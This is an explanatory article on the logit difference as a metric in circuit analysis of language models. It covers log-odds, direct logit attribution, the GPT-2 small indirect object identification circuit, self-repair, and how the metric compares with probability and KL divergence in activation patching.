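# Logit difference as a metric in circuit analysis of language models

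## What a logit difference is and why it suits transformers

The logit difference measures how strongly a language model favours one possible next word over another. It is the raw score the model gives the correct word minus the raw score it gives a chosen wrong one. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network, when they look for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give it as their example of a task metric in *Beyond Patching*.

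The usual example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Since John is giving the drink, the right continuation is "Mary". The logit difference here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

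### The machinery

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors to which the attention heads and MLP in every layer add their outputs. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

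A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour. They find or test circuits by altering the model's computation as it runs. Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its output with zero, an average or its output on another prompt.

Activation patching uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt, a near copy in which the right answer is different or missing. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, swaps in a component's output from the run on the other, and measures how much the model's answer changes. If the corrupted prompt has Mary giving John the drink, the right answer becomes "John", and the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

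### From scores to odds

Write z for a logit and p for a probability. The definition is then

LD = z(correct) − z(incorrect)

with both logits taken from the same model on the same prompt. (The phrase has another use, as in Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, where it means the gap between the logits that a fine-tuned model and its base model give the same token.)

Softmax sets the probability of "Mary" at e^z(Mary) divided by S, where S is the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. The probability of "John" has the same S underneath. Divide one by the other and S drops out:

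p(Mary) / p(John) = e^(z(Mary) − z(John))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

z(Mary) − z(John) = ln( p(Mary) / p(John) )

The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names. At 0, they are equally likely. At 3, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of "Mary", and each additional unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A negative value means "John" is more likely.

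The logit difference does not show how likely either name is in absolute terms. A model that gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 3% has a logit difference of 3.0, and so does a model that gives them 0.6% and 0.03%.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the difference between two logits, because the constant cancels. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a single logit has an arbitrary baseline. Adding 1 to every logit raises the logit of "Mary" but leaves the model's output exactly the same, so anyone who tracked that logit alone would record an effect where there was none. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for ablated layers, avoids this problem by subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary before measuring anything. This removes a boost common to all tokens, but not a boost that only names share,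 which subtracting the logit of "John" would remove.

### A direction in the residual stream

To produce its logits, a transformer takes the residual stream at the last position, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of a token is the dot product of that token's unembedding vector u with the normalised residual vector x. (A constant from the final normalisation adds to this.) Subtracting one logit from another gives

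LD = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · x

The bracketed term is a fixed vector that depends only on the two tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls it the logit difference direction. The model favours "Mary" over "John" to the extent that its final state lies along that direction.

The final state is a sum of everything the components have added, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. A researcher can therefore take each component's output by itself, project it onto the direction, and read off how much of the logit difference it supplied. This is direct logit attribution. Here is an invented example with four attention heads:

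| Component | Added to the "Mary" logit | Added to the "John" logit | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Head B | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Head C | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Head D | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | +5.8 | +2.8 | +3.0 |

The contributions of heads A, B and C add up to 3.0, or odds of 20 to 1. Head C is a negative component, meaning that it pushes the model away from the correct answer. Head D raises the logit of every name by 4, so its contribution is 0. It may well be the reason the model predicts a name at all, and it would rank first if the researcher looked only at the "Mary" logit, but it doesn't affect which name the model favors. Head B's contribution comes entirely from lowering the "John" logit, which the last column does not show. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason.

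They also argue that logit differences are something like the natural unit of a transformer. Suppose a component always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. In the example sentence, this adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, while the effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what that probability was before. They concede that some components are exceptions, because their contribution changes with the output of earlier components.

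Each head's contribution to a logit can be split further, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides the contribution among those positions, then adds up the pieces over spans of the prompt. Some of the total logit difference may not come from any component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small's final normalisation step raises the logit of "John", the more common token, by about 1 relative to "Mary", when the total logit difference is about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this effect.

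Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final sum, and it credits any effect through later components to those components. This can mislead because later layers sometimes erase what an earlier one wrote. The method then assigns large, opposite contributions to the two, even though the erased information never reached the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) constructed such cases in a small four-layer model. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the logit for "bottom" exceeded the logit for "top" by 1.07, and a head in the first layer had a high attribution score. The logit difference attributed to that head did not change when it received unrelated text instead, so its score did not depend on the content of the prompt.

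### The final layer norm

The sum in the table is exact only if we treat the divisor in GPT-2's final layer norm as fixed. Before the unembedding step, this layer norm subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of this is linear except the division, because σ depends on the whole residual vector and hence on every component.

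The common remedy is to hold σ at its value from the actual run, as *The Hydra Effect* does with the similar normalisation in its models. Every contribution is then divided by the same number, and the contributions add up to the whole. However, a head's contribution does not exactly equal how much the logits would change if that head's output were missing from the final sum, because removing it would also change σ and so rescale everything left behind.

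Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared attribution at fixed σ with the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small. To measure the direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector, recomputed the layer norm, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of σ, and 58% in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and the layer norm left in.

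The error of half the effect applies to single logits, and algebra suggests that the error may be smaller for logit differences. The attribution differs from the direct effect by the score of everything else in the residual stream multiplied by the change in 1/σ. In the table's example, if removing head A shrinks σ by 10%, the other heads' contribution to the "Mary" logit grows from 2.8 to 3.1, so head A's direct effect on that logit is 2.7, not the attributed 3.0. Their contribution to the logit difference grows only from 0.5 to 0.56, so head A's direct effect on the difference is 2.44, against an attributed 2.5. The error is smaller for the difference because the part common to both names cancels, which leaves less to rescale. Baroni and colleagues did not report the error for logit differences, so it is unclear how far this holds in practice.

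To test whether certain heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with a name's unembedding vector, leaving out the final layer norm. They acknowledge in a footnote that the resulting values are not properly scaled, and add that attempts to approximate the layer norm were complicated and produced similar correlations and scatter plots.

That is a fair defence for a correlation, and *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) offers some independent support. It repeated its attributions for individual neurons by patching their direct paths to the output, and the results differed only in magnitude. The signs and rough ranking of contributions therefore look dependable, but their exact sizes less so. The shortcut is still in use, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* also ignores layer normalisation in its decomposition.

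### Choosing the contrast token

The contrast token, the incorrect token whose logit the researcher subtracts, determines what the experiment measures. Comparing "Mary" with "John" tests which of the two names the model favours. Computation that identifies the next word as a name, or the sentence as English, raises both logits about equally, so its effect cancels. If "the" replaces "John", the experiment tests whether the model favours a name at all. Head D in the table, which contributed nothing to the difference between the two names, would then contribute about 4, provided it doesn't change the logit of "the".

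Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed the same dependence for words in the prompt. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a contrast, standard methods for finding the most important prompt word tend to pick "from", which mainly fixes the grammatical form of the next word. The contrastive method takes the gradient of one token's score minus another's, instead of the gradient of a single score. It picks "dog" when "barking" is contrasted with "crying", and "stop" when the contrast is "walking".

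They tested it on sentence pairs where the word that determines the correct choice is known in advance. For example, "teenagers" is the evidence for choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". In two models, with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, the contrastive versions generally matched the known evidence better than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same subtraction to its own measure, computing a prompt word's contribution to the logit difference as its contribution to the target's logit minus its contribution to the other token's logit.

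Neither token has to be the correct answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) subtracts the logit of the true answer from that of a false, counterfactual one, so a positive value means that the false answer has the higher logit.

Many tasks have more than two candidate answers, and researchers have stretched the formula in several ways to fit them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to rate their own answers by choosing among ten phrases that run from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Their metric is the logit of the phrase the model chose in the undisturbed run minus the mean logit of the nine others:

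LD = z(chosen) − (1/9) · Σ z(other nine)

They preferred this to a probability because the model's computations are linear in the logits until the final softmax. A constant added to every logit still cancels, but the interpretation as odds changes. The value is now the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen phrase's probability and the geometric mean of the other nine phrases' probabilities, so a few very unlikely phrases can lower that mean and raise the metric.

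For subject-verb agreement, where a prompt such as "The book on the table" calls for any singular verb, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a version with sums on both sides:

LD = Σ z(singular verbs) − Σ z(plural verbs)

When the metric is the difference between the summed logits of two lists of tokens, a constant c added to every logit cancels only if the lists have the same length. Otherwise, it shifts the result by c times the difference in length, so the result depends on the arbitrary baseline. Using means instead of sums also makes the constant cancel.

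A model gives logits for only one token at a time, so longer answers are usually scored by their first token. This works only if the candidates begin with different tokens. Two phrases that both opened with "Almost" would share a logit, and their difference would be zero whatever the model was about to write. Kumaran and colleagues reworded their list of phrases so that every first token was unique. Wang and colleagues had avoided the problem by using only single-token names.

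## How the 2022 indirect object identification study used the metric

Before the 2022 study, one influential line of work measured causal effects with probabilities. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the neurons and attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. They divided the probability of the answer that goes against a stereotype by that of the stereotypical answer. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

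The logarithm of this ratio is a logit difference, here the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". Vig and colleagues reported the proportional change in the ratio, which is about 93 in this example, while the logit difference rises from −2.0 to 2.6. The proportional change equals e^ΔLD − 1, where ΔLD is the change in the logit difference, so a few prompts with large changes can dominate its mean more easily than the mean of ΔLD. Vig and colleagues also tried other measures, including the difference between the two probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1, and reported that their findings held.

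### The task and the baseline

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from lists of common words. The two names could come in either order in the first clause. The right answer was always the indirect object ("Mary"), and the contrast token was the subject ("John").

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over reference sentences that used the same template as the original but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it was or whether it had appeared before. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every original sentence repeats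 one.

Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. The difference was above zero, meaning the model scored "Mary" higher than "John", in 99.3% of examples, yet the mean probability of "Mary" was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, so if "Mary" has a probability of 49%, "John" has about 1.4%. The remaining half goes to other words, which don't affect the logit difference.

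*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts right. This doesn't contradict the 99.3%, because the test was stricter. They counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, so "Mary" had to score higher than every other word, not just "John". Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys". The model may have been continuing with a phrase like "the keys to the car", in which case it could fail this test and still give "Mary" a much higher logit than "John".

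### Working back from the logits

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component react. It can't tell whether the head affects the logits itself or acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It uses an IOI sentence and its three-name counterpart:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
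2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving one head its output from the three-name sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual.
3. Record what arrives at a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the input to a later head.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

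The study averaged the result over more than 200 sentence pairs. If the logit difference falls, the path was helping the model choose "Mary", and if it rises, the path was hindering that choice.

The researchers started at the output, with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers call them name movers. As a check, they fed each head single names. The same name was among the head's five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

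Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise in logit difference. These negative name movers also read from names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later gave a fuller account of 10.7 in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, this head reads from that word and lowers its logit. This helps stop the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". In an IOI sentence, the right answer is a name already in the text, so the head lowers its logit too. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

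The next receiver was the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions they attend to. Four heads had an important effect through these queries, and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". The study calls them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. Patching what these heads read from the second "John" then revealed duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect the repetition. Further patching revealed the heads whose output the induction heads use.

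| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by reading from "went", the word after the first "John" |
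| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to "went" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

The metric also helped to work out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues suspected two signals: which name was repeated, and where it first appeared. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different, and found that a simple sum fitted the results:

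LD ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

In the formula, the position and name variables are each 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts a logit difference of −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The average error was 7% of the baseline logit difference. Position matters more than the name's identity, and the two effects roughly add up. Probabilities would have obscured this pattern.

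### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, much less than expected if these heads produce the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over much of their role. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, while others attend equally to both names or favour the subject. The negative heads also changed, and head 10.7 now made a positive contribution.

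A head's direct contribution to the logit difference can therefore be far larger than the drop caused by removing it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in their own set-up in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, and ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

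Backups are hard to find in an intact model because a head that matters only when another fails can look just like an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew once the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tried that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the logit difference reached 97%, but this method had an advantage because it is close to how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups.

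Wang and colleagues suggested that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. For that model's middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Self-repair on IOI occurs partly because the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after this ablation, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads contribute differently, by reading more from a name when the name movers are no longer copying it.

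In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Some of it comes from the final layer norm, which usually scales up whatever remains after an ablation. They roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also saw the backup heads moving names in ordinary text, so the name "backup" fits their role on IOI sentences better than their general behavior.

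In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which earlier researchers doubted. In their account, a later component's contribution changes linearly with the strength of an earlier signal, with or without ablation. Ablation moves the model along that line and doesn't switch on a dormant part. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven contributed more as the earlier signal weakened. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those seven heads, but it leaves the other three unexplained.

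Underestimating a component's importance may do only limited practical damage to circuit research. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can often still identify them despite a large underestimate. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

### Three tests of the circuit

To test the 26 heads together, Wang and colleagues defined a score for any circuit C:

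F(C) = the mean logit difference over IOI sentences when everything outside C is ablated

The ablation covered only attention heads, including the circuit's own heads at positions where they had no assigned role. It left the MLPs intact. The MLPs do affect the logit difference, since ablating all of them after the first layer took it to −1.1.

Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full model M. The gap between their logit differences, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which the study reports as 87% of the model's performance. This percentage applies to the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds. The odds fall by a larger proportion, from about 35 to 1 for the model, at 3.56, to 22 to 1 for the circuit, at 3.10.

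A much cruder circuit did better on this test. It left out the backup and negative heads and some of the induction and duplicate token heads, yet its gap was only 0.1. The omissions probably cancelled out, because leaving out helpful heads lowers the logit difference and leaving out negative heads raises it. A mean logit difference close to the model's is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right parts.

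Completeness is a more demanding test. It removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and asks whether they still perform alike:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K within C

There were too many sets of heads to check them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes of heads. Only the full circuit passed these tests. They then built up sets one head at a time, choosing each head for its effect on the score. With this search, they found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The crude circuit's worst gaps were similar. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to say what the circuit was missing.

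Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for some K

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. This standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. The absolute value also hides the direction of the effect. The third name mover passed the test even though removing it, with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

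### Sentences that repeat both names

The circuit relies on only one name being repeated, so repeating the other name too could make the model produce the wrong name. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. As a control, they inserted a sentence that mentioned John again instead.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
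|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

As predicted, repeating "Mary" cut the logit difference by about two-thirds. The two metrics also diverged in the control, where the probability of the correct name rose noticeably but the logit difference barely changed.

Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the model and the circuit on their own templates. On the original type of sentence, the logit difference was 3.48 for the model and 3.12 for the circuit. When "Mary" appeared twice, the model's logit difference fell to 2.12 and the circuit's only to 2.72. When the name appeared three times, the model's was 1.23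 and the circuit's was 3.17, or 259% of the model's value.

The circuit did so well because of how the test ablates everything outside it. The full model detects that both names are repeated, and some of its S-inhibition heads split their attention between them. In the circuit, ablation has cut off the other positions, so the duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John". Because the repetition of "Mary" goes undetected, the S-inhibition heads can suppress only "John", so the ablation in effect gives the circuit the answer. This problem doesn't arise on the original sentences, because only one name is repeated.

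When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", the circuit's logit difference dropped to 1.62 for two mentions (77% of the full model's) and 0.97 for three (79%). This required 10 extra connections in the first case and 20 in the second, but no new heads. The heads found in 2022 therefore seem to function similarly on these sentences, even though the original circuit diagram fails to predict the model's behaviour. Word order also had a strong effect that the averages don't show. With two mentions of each name, the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when the indirect object came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the subject did.

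## Logit difference against other metrics in activation patching

Wang and colleagues used the logit difference throughout, so their study can't show whether another metric would have identified the same heads. Later researchers compared metrics directly, mostly by patching one component at a time.

### The normalised effect

The usual activation patching experiment compares three runs of the model: a clean run on the clean prompt, a corrupted run on the corrupted prompt, and a patched run, which repeats the corrupted run with one component's output taken from the clean run. The researcher calculates the same logit difference in all three and works out how much of the gap the patch closed:

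effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to −1.5 scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong answer, as restoring a negative component does. A score above 1 means the logit difference is larger in favour of the right answer than it was in the clean run.

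The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If an early head sends a signal through a later one, patching either head may close most of the gap, so both get a high score for the same signal.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction of patching denoising, and the reverse, in which a corrupted output is patched into the clean run, noising. The two can identify different components. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, only noising finds them, because denoising restores one while the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, only denoising finds them. Backup heads resemble this second case, although they usually compensate only in part.

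### How each metric responds to the same change

Imagine a model that can choose between only two tokens. The probability of the correct one is then 1 / (1 + e^−LD). Suppose that patching a certain component always adds 2 to the logit difference:

| Logit difference | Probability of the correct token | Change in log-probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | +1.98 | Stays wrong |
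| −1 to +1 | 27% to 73% | +1.00 | Becomes right |
| +3 to +5 | 95.3% to 99.3% | +0.04 | Stays right |

The component does the same thing in every row, but the probability rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first and by 46 in the second. This is a practical problem because a corrupted run often starts with a logit difference far below zero, and a single patch rarely restores the full clean value. Nanda warns that a patch can recover half of the gap in log-probability and still look negligible when measured in probability.

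Log-probability, the logarithm of the correct token's probability, works much better while the correct token is unlikely, but it stops rising once that token is far more likely than the others. In a real model with a full vocabulary, it also rises when a component raises the logits of all names, an effect that the logit difference cancels.

Accuracy and rank change only when the correct token overtakes another one, so they can attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to push it past and none to others that contributed just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched successive layers, the rank of the answer moved only around layer 15. The probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy suitable for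 confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

KL divergence compares the model's whole output with its output in the clean run, so it needs no contrast token. The effect of a patch is the reduction in this distance:

effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

This metric suits a study of everything the model predicts. For a narrower question, such as how the model chooses between two names, it also measures changes unrelated to the choice.

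### Tests on factual recall and IOI

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these differences matter in practice. They corrupted prompts either by replacing a key word with a similar one or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the key word at the model's input.

Their first test used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time, at each position in the prompt, and added up the effects across layers. With word replacement, the total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the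 choice of metric changed which position had the larger total effect.

Meng and colleagues argued in 2022 that models process facts at the last subject token, based on experiments that corrupted prompts with noise and used probability as the metric. The evidence for this claim is weaker when the metric is logit difference. Because the right answer isn't known independently, the comparison shows that the conclusion depends on the metric but not which metric is correct. A likely explanation for the difference is that probability can exaggerate large effects relative to small ones, as the curve in the table above shows.

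Measuring probability may also help explain why patching several layers together gave such clear results. If the logit difference starts at −6, two patches that each add 2 raise the probability by about 1.6 percentage points each when applied separately, and by 11.7 points when applied together. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda found that patching five layers at once produced a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than that sum, so the metric can't be the only cause.

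In their second test, they looked for the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the right answer, and patched each head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

Logit difference detected both negative name movers, but probability missed head 11.10. Unlike a logit, a probability cannot fall below zero, and the corrupted model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, almost all of that probability, and patching head 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022.

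The result changed with the room available:

| Corruption | Mean probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run | Negative heads found by probability | Negative heads found by logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second "John" | 0.13 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 0.03 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

This is the clearest evidence against using probability, because the failure follows from how the metric is calculated and other research had already identified the heads it missed. One remedy is to divide the change in probability by the probability in the corrupted run, but this creates the opposite problem. When Zhang and Nanda tried a metric of this kind on arithmetic in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the tiny denominators greatly magnified the differences between layers.

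No setting in the main IOI comparison, including those that used logit difference, found every head of the known circuit, and all of them missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Those two heads appeared when the researchers left the second "John" alone and replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones. With this corruption, patching with logit difference found all three name movers and both negative heads, but none of the S-inhibition heads. Patching with KL divergence found the name movers but missed the negative heads. Finding the name movers therefore depended more on the choice of corrupted prompt than on the metric.

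Logit difference also detected more heads than probability on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With word replacement, logit difference detected five heads, and probability detected three of them. Earlier studies with more careful methods had also found one of the two extra heads, 6.9, but not the other, 10.4, so detecting more heads is not necessarily better.

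The noise results need more caution. In clean IOI prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. After noise, they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise, which suggests that the noise had disrupted other parts of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, and logit difference over probability. They regard KL divergence as a reasonable alternative. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only patched clean outputs into corrupted runs.

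### When damage looks like recovery

The main weakness of logit difference in this kind of experiment arises because the corrupted run prefers the wrong token. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model until it prefers neither token brings the difference to 0. The normalised effect is then (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch appears to recover half of the behaviour even though it restored none of it.

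Other metrics can separate some of these cases. In the following invented example, the clean model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 3%, the corrupted model gives them the reverse, and three different patches make the names equally likely. Each effect is a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs on that metric:

| What the patch does | Probability of "Mary" | Effect by logit difference | Effect by log-probability | Effect by probability |
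|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the "Mary" logit by 3 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Lowers the "John" logit by 3 | 7% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Makes all 50,000 tokens equally likely | 0.002% | 0.50 | −2.44 | −0.05 |

Only the first patch adds support for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list log-probability as free of this false positive, and it does identify the third patch as a false positive. But the log-probability of "Mary" still rises somewhat under the second patch, because lowering one token's probability raises all the others. Nanda pointed this out in his earlier post.

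He suspected a real case of this in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. GPT-2 splits each name into four tokens, and patching at either the third or the fourth had a large effect on the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". He speculated that the model recognises the Colosseum at the third token, "se", and the Eiffel Tower at the fourth, "Tower". A patch at the third position would then mostly destroy information about the Colosseum, while a patch at the fourth would supply information about the Eiffel Tower. He suggested subtracting the logit of a third city, such as Berlin, from that of "Paris" instead, because lowering the "Rome" logit alone would not change that difference.

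Using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names can also help. The model then has little reason to prefer "John" to "Mary", so the corrupted logit difference should be close to 0, and a patch that only flattens the output barely changes it. This is the same prompt with which probability failed to detect either negative head.

A component's real function may be to lower the wrong answer's logit, so a drop in that logit isn't always a sign of damage. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, chose their metric partly to detect such components. They studied how telling a model to answer as a certain kind of student changes its answers to multiple-choice questions. For each patch, they measured the change in the correct option's logit minus the change in the mean logit of all four options. This equals three-quarters of the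 change in the difference between the correct option's logit and the mean logit of the three wrong options. They also recorded whether the correct option's logit became the highest of the four.

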